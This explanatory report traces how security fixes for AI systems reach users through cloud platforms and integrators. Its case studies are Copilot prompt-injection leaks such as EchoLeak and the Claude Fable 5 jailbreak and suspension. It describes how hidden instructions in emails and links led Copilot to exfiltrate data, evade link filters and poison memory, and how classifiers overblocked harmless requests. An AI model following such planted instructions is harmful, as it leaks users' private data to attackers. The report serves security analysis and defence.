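# How security fixes reach deployed AI systems through cloud providers and integrators

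## What a fix is and how it travels

A security fix for an AI system is a change that removes a flaw or makes it harder to exploit. With ordinary software, somebody finds a bug, the vendor writes a patch, and customers install it. Fixing an AI system is less straightforward because several companies usually supply its parts, and the company able to write a fix is often not the one that has to install it.

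The developer is the company that trains a model and can change its safeguards or its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds). A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, offers other companies' models to its own customers. An integrator, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, builds a product on a model or AI component that someone else made. Open-source maintainers, some of them volunteers, write much of the software between the model and the finished product.

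The flaws differ too. Many are programming errors in the software around the model. Others are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI system that reads it follows them as if they came from its user.

### The layers and who can change them

Firms draw the lines in different places, but most deployed systems have something like these seven layers.

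| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the answer | The developer; for published weights, anyone with a copy, in that copy only |
| Safety classifier | A separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers | Whoever operates the safeguard, often the developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's text | The integrator, or the developer in its own products |
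| Inference server | Software that loads a model and answers requests to it | Maintainers write the change; whoever runs the machines installs it |
| Gateway | Passes requests to one model or another | Whoever runs it: developer, cloud platform or integrator |
| Connected tools | Let the model read mail, search files or run code | The tool's maker changes the tool; the integrator sets its permissions |
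| Product | The application that people use | The integrator |

Each layer also depends on other people's code. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the direct dependencies of 48 open-source projects that firms use in production and found 4,664 pieces of other software that the projects need to run. Those dependencies have dependencies of their own, for a total of 11,508 packages.

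Only the developer can retrain a model whose weights it has kept private. If it releases them as open weights, which anyone may download, it cannot change or recall the copies, and a corrected version helps only the people who download it.

It is harder to tell from outside who controls the inference server, because the cloud platform that bills the customer may not run it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon Bedrock has a separate account for each model developer in each region and copies the developer's inference and training software into it. The developer has no access to that account, so it has to give AWS any corrected version and wait for AWS to deploy it. On 11 May, AWS also opened a second route, Claude Platform on AWS, which is operated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (AWS, 2026). Customers can reach both routes through the same AWS account. On Microsoft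 Foundry, Claude can be hosted on either Microsoft's Azure infrastructure or Anthropic's own, and Anthropic operates both options, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

### Pinned versions and aliases

An integrator's code calls a model by name, and the type of name determines whether the integrator gets new versions automatically. A pinned version is a fixed model version, traditionally with a date in its name, that the integrator keeps calling until the operator withdraws it. An alias is a name that the operator can point to a newer version without the integrator changing anything.

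OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recommended using a named model in production instead, and on 7 October OpenAI moved the alias to a newer snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* also recommended a specific version for production applications, and said that Anthropic's aliases moved to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of its release.

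The advice makes sense for an integrator, which has tuned its prompts, tests and filters to the behaviour of one version. An unannounced change to the model can break all of them at once. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. They point out that an integrator can roll back its own parts but cannot restore the provider's old model.

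Pinning a model version prevents unexpected changes, but it can also delay fixes. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind an existing model ID and releases any update under a new one. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this has applied even to IDs without a date, which look like aliases but are not. An integrator therefore gets retrained weights only when it changes the model ID in its own code, which it may put off until Anthropic retires the old version. But Anthropic can change the safety classifiers, the request router and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next piece of text) without changing the ID, so a fix to the classifiers can reach an integrator much sooner than a fix to the weights for the same jailbreak.

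### Five kinds of fix

Retraining the weights is the most thorough fix, but Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchBench* that it is expensive and may disturb behaviour that was already correct. *Patcher* (2026) describes a lighter method, "model patching", which adjusts a deployed model's parameters to correct a specific failure without full retraining. However, a fix based on a user's report may address only the symptom. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training (a hidden trigger that switches the safeguards off), engineers can correct the model's answer to the reported prompt while the trigger still works in every other prompt.

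Updating a safety classifier does not change the main model. For a hosted service, this is a server-side fix, meaning the operator updates its own machines and customers install nothing, but it is not instant. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model in August 2026 to stop it from blocking harmless questions, the work took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, collected comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the change. Updating a classifier to block a new attack requires much the same steps.

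The fix that integrators can make themselves is to change a prompt or a permission. Changing a prompt is less reliable. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports a test on "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Before repair, 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill led to unsafe behaviour; after the researchers rewrote the instructions, 3 did. In one of the three, the new instructions told the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script immediately without a warning. In the other two, the researchers had put the prohibition in a troubleshooting section that was not part of the steps the agent followed. A permission is more reliable because ordinary software enforces it whatever text the model produces. For example, an agent without access to the payments system cannot send money, even if a cleverly worded email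 tells it to.

A code patch repairs the inference server, the gateway, a tool or the product. Publicly known flaws in this code usually get a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so an operator can look up whether its version is affected. The patch does nothing until the operator installs it, and sometimes no patch is available. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 language-model software projects between January 2023 and October 2024, and found fixes for only 300.

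Withdrawal means switching the system off, which ends the exposure at once but also stops every legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a withdrawal that the company did not choose. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order prompted by a report of a jailbreak barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Nobody can withdraw open weights this way, because other people have copies.

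### Closing a flaw and shrinking it

A code patch can remove a flaw completely. The standard example is SQL injection. An attacker might type a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into the name field of a web form, and a vulnerable program passes it to the database to run. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

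In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the resemblance between the two problems misleads people. A language model receives the integrator's instructions and the attacker's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no internal boundary between instructions and data for a patch to enforce. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the instructions or by marking the untrusted text, but he thinks it quite likely that no complete cure will ever exist. He advises limiting the damage instead, so that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those that party would have. His doubt about a cure rests on how current models work, and a different design might overturn it, but it fits the record of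 partial defences so far.

Engineers also check the two kinds of repair differently. They can read a code change line by line and confirm that the dangerous code path is gone. When the fix changes a model's weights, they can only try prompts and count the failures, and an attacker can still write a prompt that they didn't test.

Code patches fail too. Wang and colleagues judged 24 of the 300 fixes they studied (8%) ineffective and traced 34 further vulnerabilities to them. One case involved LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, which ran Python code that a model had generated. The maintainers' patch rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, but an attacker got around it with code that had no underscores. The patch only filtered out known attacks. David C warns against the same approach to prompts because a prompt can be rephrased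 in endless ways. A code patch is final only if it removes the path that the attack uses, which maintainers do not always manage to do.

Evidence that a jailbreak fix works comes as rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, had testers attack an older classifier system and a newer design. The testers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The rate roughly halved, though an estimate based on two bypasses is shaky. The final system, a later refinement, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier generation. Better research can therefore reduce both successful attacks and needless refusals.

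The trade-off between blocking attacks and flagging harmless requests tends to return when a fix is made under time pressure. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Fable 5 jailbreak report blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figures, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

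Canesse and colleagues measured the side effects of such repairs. They collected prompts to which small open models had given harmful answers, then applied four methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. For each prompt they tested 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, which shared either its structure or its alarming words. On Google's Gemma 4B, the crudest method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but cut the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. On Qwen 3B, a more selective method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5% and cut answers to harmless neighbours only from 98.6% to 94.2%.

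General tests can miss the damage. On Llama 8B, one method lowered the score on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, by 0.07 points and the score on the harmless neighbours by 26.3 points. These models are small and the methods are experimental, so the size of these effects will not carry over to a commercial classifier. Still, an operator that checks a fix only against the reported attack and a general benchmark could ship one that does similar damage without noticing.

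### The dates that matter

Any fix has four important dates. The first is when the flaw is reported, at which point at least one outsider, whether a researcher, a customer or an attacker, is known to be aware of it. The second is when the party able to write the fix has a working version. The third is when the fix goes live, which happens separately on each channel, such as the developer's own service, each cloud platform and each integrator's product. The fourth is when the last vulnerable copy is gone, which for some flaws never happens.

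A deployment's exposure window runs from the day an outsider learns of the flaw until that deployment is no longer vulnerable. The patch gap is the part of that window in which a fix exists upstream but has not reached the deployment. If a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March, the maintainers release a patch on 11 March and a hospital installs it on 30 April, the hospital's exposure window is 60 days and its patch gap is 50.

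When a company hosts its own product, as Microsoft does with Microsoft 365 Copilot, it can deploy a server-side fix to the product's own software almost as soon as the fix is ready, leaving almost no patch gap. When customers run the software on their own servers, nobody has a complete list of the copies, so the date the last one was patched is at best an estimate from surveys. An attacker may also have found the flaw before the recorded starting date and had no reason to report it, so published exposure windows are usually minimums.

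The definitions are hard to apply to jailbreaks and prompt injection, because being "no longer vulnerable" to them is a matter of degree. The workable convention is to date the fix to the day the operator's change blocks the reported technique, and to give the attack's remaining success rate if it has been measured.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A flaw in a popular model's software becomes known on day 0, and the developer has a fix ready on day 10. The fix then spreads as follows, and counting stops on day 365.

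| Share of use | Route | Day the fix goes live | Contribution to mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Developer's own service | 10 | 0.50 × 10 = 5 days |
| 30% | Cloud platforms | 17 | 0.30 × 17 = 5.1 days |
| 15% | Integrators that update by hand | 70 | 0.15 × 70 = 10.5 days |
| 5% | Copies that nobody maintains | Still open on day 365 | 0.05 × 365 = 18.25 days |

The mean exposure, weighted by use, is 5 + 5.1 + 10.5 + 18.25 = 38.85 days. The last 5% of use accounts for 18.25 of those days, or 47%.

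On day 10 the developer accurately announces a fix, but half of all use is still vulnerable that evening. The vulnerable share falls to 20% a week later and stays at that level for almost two months. Mean exposure is 38.85 days and the mean patch gap is 38.85 − 10 = 28.85 days, so about three quarters of the exposure comes after the fix exists.

If the developer had worked twice as fast and finished on day 5, the fix would have arrived five days earlier by every route except the abandoned copies, and the mean would drop to 34.1 days. If the developer had still taken ten days but someone had fixed the abandoned copies on day 70, the same day as the integrators, the mean would drop to 24.1 days. In this example, the second change reduces the mean three times as much as the first.

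The mean also depends on when counting stops, because the last 5% of copies never close. Extending the count to day 730 raises the mean to 57.1 days, even though no more copies close in the second year. A mean exposure is close to meaningless without its cut-off date, and it should appear with the share of copies still open on that date.

Weighting by use also treats an attack as equally likely to land anywhere, but an attacker who can scan for vulnerable machines will look for the 5%.

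## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one company controls every layer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, runs on Microsoft's own servers. OpenAI trained the underlying model, but Microsoft owns the search system that supplies it with data, the filters around it and the page that displays its answers. This is close to an integrated supply chain, in which a single company controls model, hosting and product. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the best-documented Copilot flaw, stayed open for about five months by its finders' count, even though fixes reach customers almost at once.

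### An email that nobody opened

Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) described the attack for the company's research team in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot first searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An attacker could therefore get text into that input by emailing the employee. The employee didn't have to open the email, but it had to be in the mailbox when they asked Copilot about a related subject. The researchers made Copilot more likely to retrieve the attack text by writing one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeating the same instructions in each.

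Those instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. Copilot then included that address in its answer as the source of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested the address and sent the stolen text to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had foreseen most of this, but the email still got past its defences. A classifier screened incoming content for prompt injection, but the email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The page could load images only from approved domains. One of those belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch content from any other address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own service. Copilot normally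 names its sources, but the email included an instruction not to name it as a source.

The gaps in the link filter and the domain list were ordinary bugs that a code change can fix completely. Retraining the classifier, like other defences against prompt injection, only makes an attack harder. Ravia identified the central failure as allowing text from outside the company to direct the model to data from inside it.

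### Months to write the fix, almost no time to distribute it

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then discovered further problems around the flaw in May. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April but held it back when the further problems emerged. The difference affects how long users were exposed, since a partial fix deployed in April would have blocked some versions of the attack a month before the rest.

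The complete fix was probably in place by the end of May. Ravia's write-up, dated 31 May, describes organisations as having been at risk "until recently". Microsoft published its advisory and Aim its research on 11 June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft had patched the flaw on the server side and that customers did not need to do anything.

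So producing the fix took up almost the whole exposure window. Microsoft wrote in *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) that it releases a cloud fix as soon as the fix is ready and tested, without waiting for its monthly patch day, and that all users get it at the same time. The patch gap for EchoLeak was therefore close to zero, unless Microsoft did have a usable fix in April and held it back. If customers had run Copilot themselves, the slow part, getting each of them to install the fix, would have started in June.

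Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side". He said that the type of flaw was new, that bringing in the right Microsoft teams and teaching them about it took time, and that the problems found in May added work. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft thanked Aim and promised additional layers of defence but gave no reason for the delay, so the only explanation on record comes from the finders.

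Novelty can't fully explain how long the fix took, because Microsoft had taken about as long to fix a similar flaw a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found as invisible characters in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

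### The leaks that came afterwards

The security company Varonis has found three more leaks since EchoLeak, and the two with known report dates took about as long to fix as EchoLeak, or longer. This suggests that EchoLeak's repair was not slow mainly because Microsoft's teams were unfamiliar with this type of attack.

The Reprompt attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot's real website could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran when the victim clicked. Copilot's safeguard removed private data only from the first outgoing web request, so the researchers bypassed it by asking Copilot to do everything twice. Red Hot Cyber dates the report to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January 2026, and Windows Central (2026) gives the same months.

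SearchLeak affected the business product. The Next Web described it as three chained bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a microsoft.com link. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. The advisory does not give the dates when the flaw was reported and fixed.

Another one-click leak in Copilot Personal took even longer to fix. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). The researchers found out how to exploit it by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Its answer included an undocumented setting that made this possible.

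| Leak | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and hidden link | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 (found) | July 2024 | About 5 months |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Probably late May 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | No date in the advisory | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
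| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

OpenAI fixed a similar leak faster. ShadowLeak used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI learned of it in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). OpenAI also controls its product from end to end, so distribution does not explain the difference of several months in how long the two fixes took. One comparison is not enough to rank the two companies, since one leak may have been harder to fix than the other.

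### Whether the same flaw keeps coming back

Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on Aim's write-up, thought EchoLeak was an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In his view, any system will have this problem if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data out. Aim had proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for EchoLeak, arguing that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, but Willison thought the pattern was too old to need a new name.

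All five Copilot leaks fit his description, though the bugs differ. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text arrived by email and the data left through an image. In Reprompt, the text arrived in a link and Copilot itself fetched the attacker's address, so repairing EchoLeak's link filter would not have stopped it. Varonis calls the two fundamentally different because Reprompt worked without the victim typing a prompt or connecting any other service to Copilot. That is a fair description of how the attacks got in, but in both cases an attacker's text directed an assistant that could read private data and contact outside servers.

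One research team that was looking for such flaws found three of the five, so the number of discoveries is not evidence of whether Copilot is getting safer or less safe. The individual fixes have some value. Gruss said his team spent about three months taking Copilot apart before it had a working attack, and most of the obstacles it faced were earlier defences.

Preventing this whole class of leak would mean removing one of Willison's three conditions. Amazon did this in part with Amazon Q for Business, another workplace assistant. *Trust No AI* reports that after a researcher showed that links in the assistant's answers could carry data out, Amazon stopped displaying them as links. This closes that route whatever the model writes, but users lose the links. In CoSnitch, data left through Copilot's ability to open and summarise a web page, which is harder to give up. Gruss believes the long-term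 answer is a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Until someone manages that or removes the features, more leaks of this kind are likely, and Microsoft will have to fix each one separately.

### What customers could see and do

While EchoLeak remained unfixed, customers had no patch to install and no version number to check against a list of affected versions. They also had no warning, because Aim kept its findings confidential until Microsoft had finished the fix.

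Aim has given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* blames Copilot's default configuration in its questions and answers, and says organisations could label sensitive documents or stop Copilot from reading external email. The second answer seems more accurate, because Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads. But a customer would have needed a reason to change the setting, and the change would have stopped Copilot from answering questions about emails from any client.

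Customers would also have struggled to notice an attack. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft Teams address, and Copilot's answer did not mention the attacker's email. In Reprompt, most of the instructions came from the attacker's server after the first click, so the link alone did not reveal what Copilot had given away. The Next Web thought link filters were unlikely to flag SearchLeak's address because it was on Microsoft's own domain. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the request, so it might never have appeared in the customer's logs. Aim and Varonis sell monitoring products, which gives them a reason to stress what ordinary tools miss, but their technical point is sound because a company can't log traffic that never touches its machines.

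Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft holds the server records and may well be right, but customers have little way to check its claim.

CoSnitch shows that a server-side fix can also leave an attacker's earlier changes in place. One of its three parts let a web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory of a user. Varonis found that these entries survived a password change and stayed until the user deleted them by hand. Blocking new entries doesn't remove old ones, so Microsoft would also have to clean the stored memories. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* pointed out that outsiders don't know what Microsoft changed.

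### A CVE for a flaw that nobody has to patch

The CVE catalogue began as a guide to what needs patching, and it suited hosted services poorly. Under a 2019 rule, a cloud flaw qualified for a CVE if customers or other companies had to act. Microsoft followed that rule and usually left a flaw out of the catalogue when it could fix it alone. Researchers objected, and Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a flaw in Azure Synapse, a data service, and playing down the risk, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers*.

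In June 2024, Microsoft changed its policy and promised, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), to issue a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services, even if customers didn't need to do anything. The CVE programme had also recently changed its rules to encourage an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm *or* required action by others. Microsoft tags its entries for these cloud flaws "exclusively-hosted-service", so customers who only want to know what to install can filter them out. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that EchoLeak's entry has this tag.

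The entries contain little detail. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, describes the flaw in one sentence. It adds that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, that nobody has exploited it, and that Microsoft published the CVE for transparency. It does not identify the data at risk or the dates when the flaw was open, so a security team would not know which months of its logs to search. Microsoft used the same standard text for *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

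The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, considers the arrangement inadequate. Its *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* notes that the promises Microsoft and Google made in 2024 to disclose flaws cover only critical ones. Severity ratings involve judgement, so a provider that rates its own flaws also decides which ones the public hears about. A flaw without a CVE cannot enter the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, so the government is less able to warn the public about attacks.

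The same Copilot flaw can receive different severity ratings. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, one grade lower, because it counted no harm beyond Copilot and no tampering with data. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it 6.5 on the standard one, which is medium. In both cases Microsoft chose the rating that led to publication, which doesn't suggest that it marks flaws down to hide them. The council's objection concerns the flaws that Microsoft rates lower, which outsiders cannot count.

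### The case for repairing quietly

Microsoft made the case for quiet repair in 2022. A central fix protects all customers at once, including those who would never have installed a patch. Microsoft said it notifies affected customers and limits how widely it shares details, so that those customers can act before attackers learn of the flaw. After the policy changed, the security blogger avleonov asked what use a CVE is when the vendor has already fixed the flaw for everyone.

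Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend before it is fixed than afterward. If Aim had published in February 2025, some customers would have cut Copilot off from external email, but attackers would have had a working method months before Microsoft had a fix. Once the fix is live, secrecy no longer protects anyone using that service. Publication then lets customers search their records for signs of an attack and reconsider what they allow the assistant to read. It can also help people who use other products. Gruss said Aim hoped that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up".

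The argument for keeping a flaw confidential until it is fixed also weakens with time, because the longer the flaw stays open, the greater the chance that someone else finds it and doesn't report it. CoSnitch stayed confidential for about eight months.

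## Claude Fable 5: one model sold through its developer and three clouds

Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 through its own services and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and firms such as GitHub built it into their own products. It therefore had no single point of repair, unlike Copilot, which Microsoft could fix for every customer by changing its own servers. When a jailbreak came to light in June 2026, the exposure lasted only a few days because Anthropic switched the model off everywhere, but the repaired version took until the end of the month.

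### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests and almost all biology questions. AWS offered Fable 5 from the first day through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

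Amazon researchers then found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared the finding with administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

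Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

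Anthropic could revoke access itself on its own services, but on Bedrock it needed AWS to do so. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the AWS notice, which said that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates the notice to 9:26pm Eastern, about four hours after the order. By about 10pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

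### Whether the flaw was serious

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It said on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few simple vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could also produce the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

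A person familiar with the government's thinking, however, told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". In this person's view, the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official said other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level of Mythos.

Anthropic looked at what the researchers got out of the model, which was ordinary, while the officials looked at the capabilities the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A narrow bypass is alarming if it is a step towards a broad one, and the evidence so far favours Anthropic on that point. Government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without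 finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June, though it expects that somebody will eventually find one.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research report. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Amazon's role is harder to interpret because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Fable 5 to its own customers. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

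The complaint that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw is only partly fair. Anthropic says the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Nobody can retrain a classifier in 90 minutes. But Anthropic could have paused access without any engineering work, and it did not do so until the order forced it to.

### A classifier trained to block one technique

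Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers that the fix updated Fable 5's safety classifiers and left the model unchanged. Customers could keep calling the model by the same name, so they received the updated classifiers without editing their code.

Anthropic sets Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block ambiguous requests as well as dangerous ones. A request to find vulnerabilities, for example, might come from an attacker or a defender. The classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin is meant to limit what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, since jailbreaks often get only slightly past the classifier, where the requests are likely to be harmless. According to Anthropic, Amazon's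 technique only got through requests within this margin.

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) confirmed the 99% figure. Anthropic itself says only that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". That assessment of the old safeguards is surprising because the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension.

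A 99% block rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors usage to catch anyone who keeps trying. The classifier therefore depends on that monitoring, which requires Anthropic to keep customers' data.

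Anthropic has not published how much more often the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests, but even a small increase can affect many people because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million coding requests a day, of which 100 are attacks (both numbers are invented). If the classifier goes from blocking 1% of harmless requests to blocking 2%, about 100,000 more harmless requests fail each day to stop at most 100 attacks.

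*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days that the model refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The new classifier probably explains only the complaints about code, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions since launch. Anthropic relaxed that restriction in August. It explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it chose to start with a strict classifier, which also blocked harmless questions, and refine it later.

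### Who runs the classifier on a cloud

Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and both versions of Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so it can replace a classifier on those services just as it does on its own website. On Foundry, Microsoft offers a second set of guardrails that developers can configure for their own agents. An integrator can tighten these while it waits for a fix from Anthropic.

It is less clear who updated the classifier on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in the Bedrock manual, explains what a customer's software receives when a classifier blocks a request, but not whose machines run the classifier. AWS keeps model developers' software in accounts the developers cannot access. If the classifier is part of that software, AWS had to install the new one. If Bedrock instead sends requests to Anthropic for screening, Anthropic could have made the change alone.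 The first arrangement seems more likely because the classifier can stop an answer midway and so has to work closely with the model, but the manual is consistent with either.

To detect misuse after the fact, Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, which lets it find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Its terms also provide for human review. Bedrock customers have to agree to this before they can use Fable 5. In its launch post, AWS warned that their data would then leave its security boundary. Its shorter announcement that day said Bedrock keeps data within AWS infrastructure, which is inaccurate for Fable 5.

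Integrators also had to accept the 30-day data retention. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers of Copilot, its coding assistant, until an administrator enabled it and acknowledged the retention (GitHub, 2026). The other Claude models in Copilot had no such requirement. Companies that buy Claude through a cloud or coding tool to keep their data from the developer therefore could not achieve that with Fable 5. Retention is still the default for its successor, Fable 5.1, but some enterprise customers can get an exemption (GitHub, 2026).

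### The return on each channel

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the export controls. The company promised to make Fable 5 available on its own services the next day and on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

| Channel | Fable 5 available again | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 1 July | Anthropic's announcement |
| Amazon Bedrock | By 2:50am Eastern on 1 July, on at least one route | A reseller's test |
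| Claude Platform on AWS | Restored, date not found | Undated confirmation from Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Date not found | Google said only that it would return "soon" |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date not found | No dated notice from Microsoft found |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 July | GitHub's post on X |
| Vercel AI Gateway | 1 July | Vercel's changelog |

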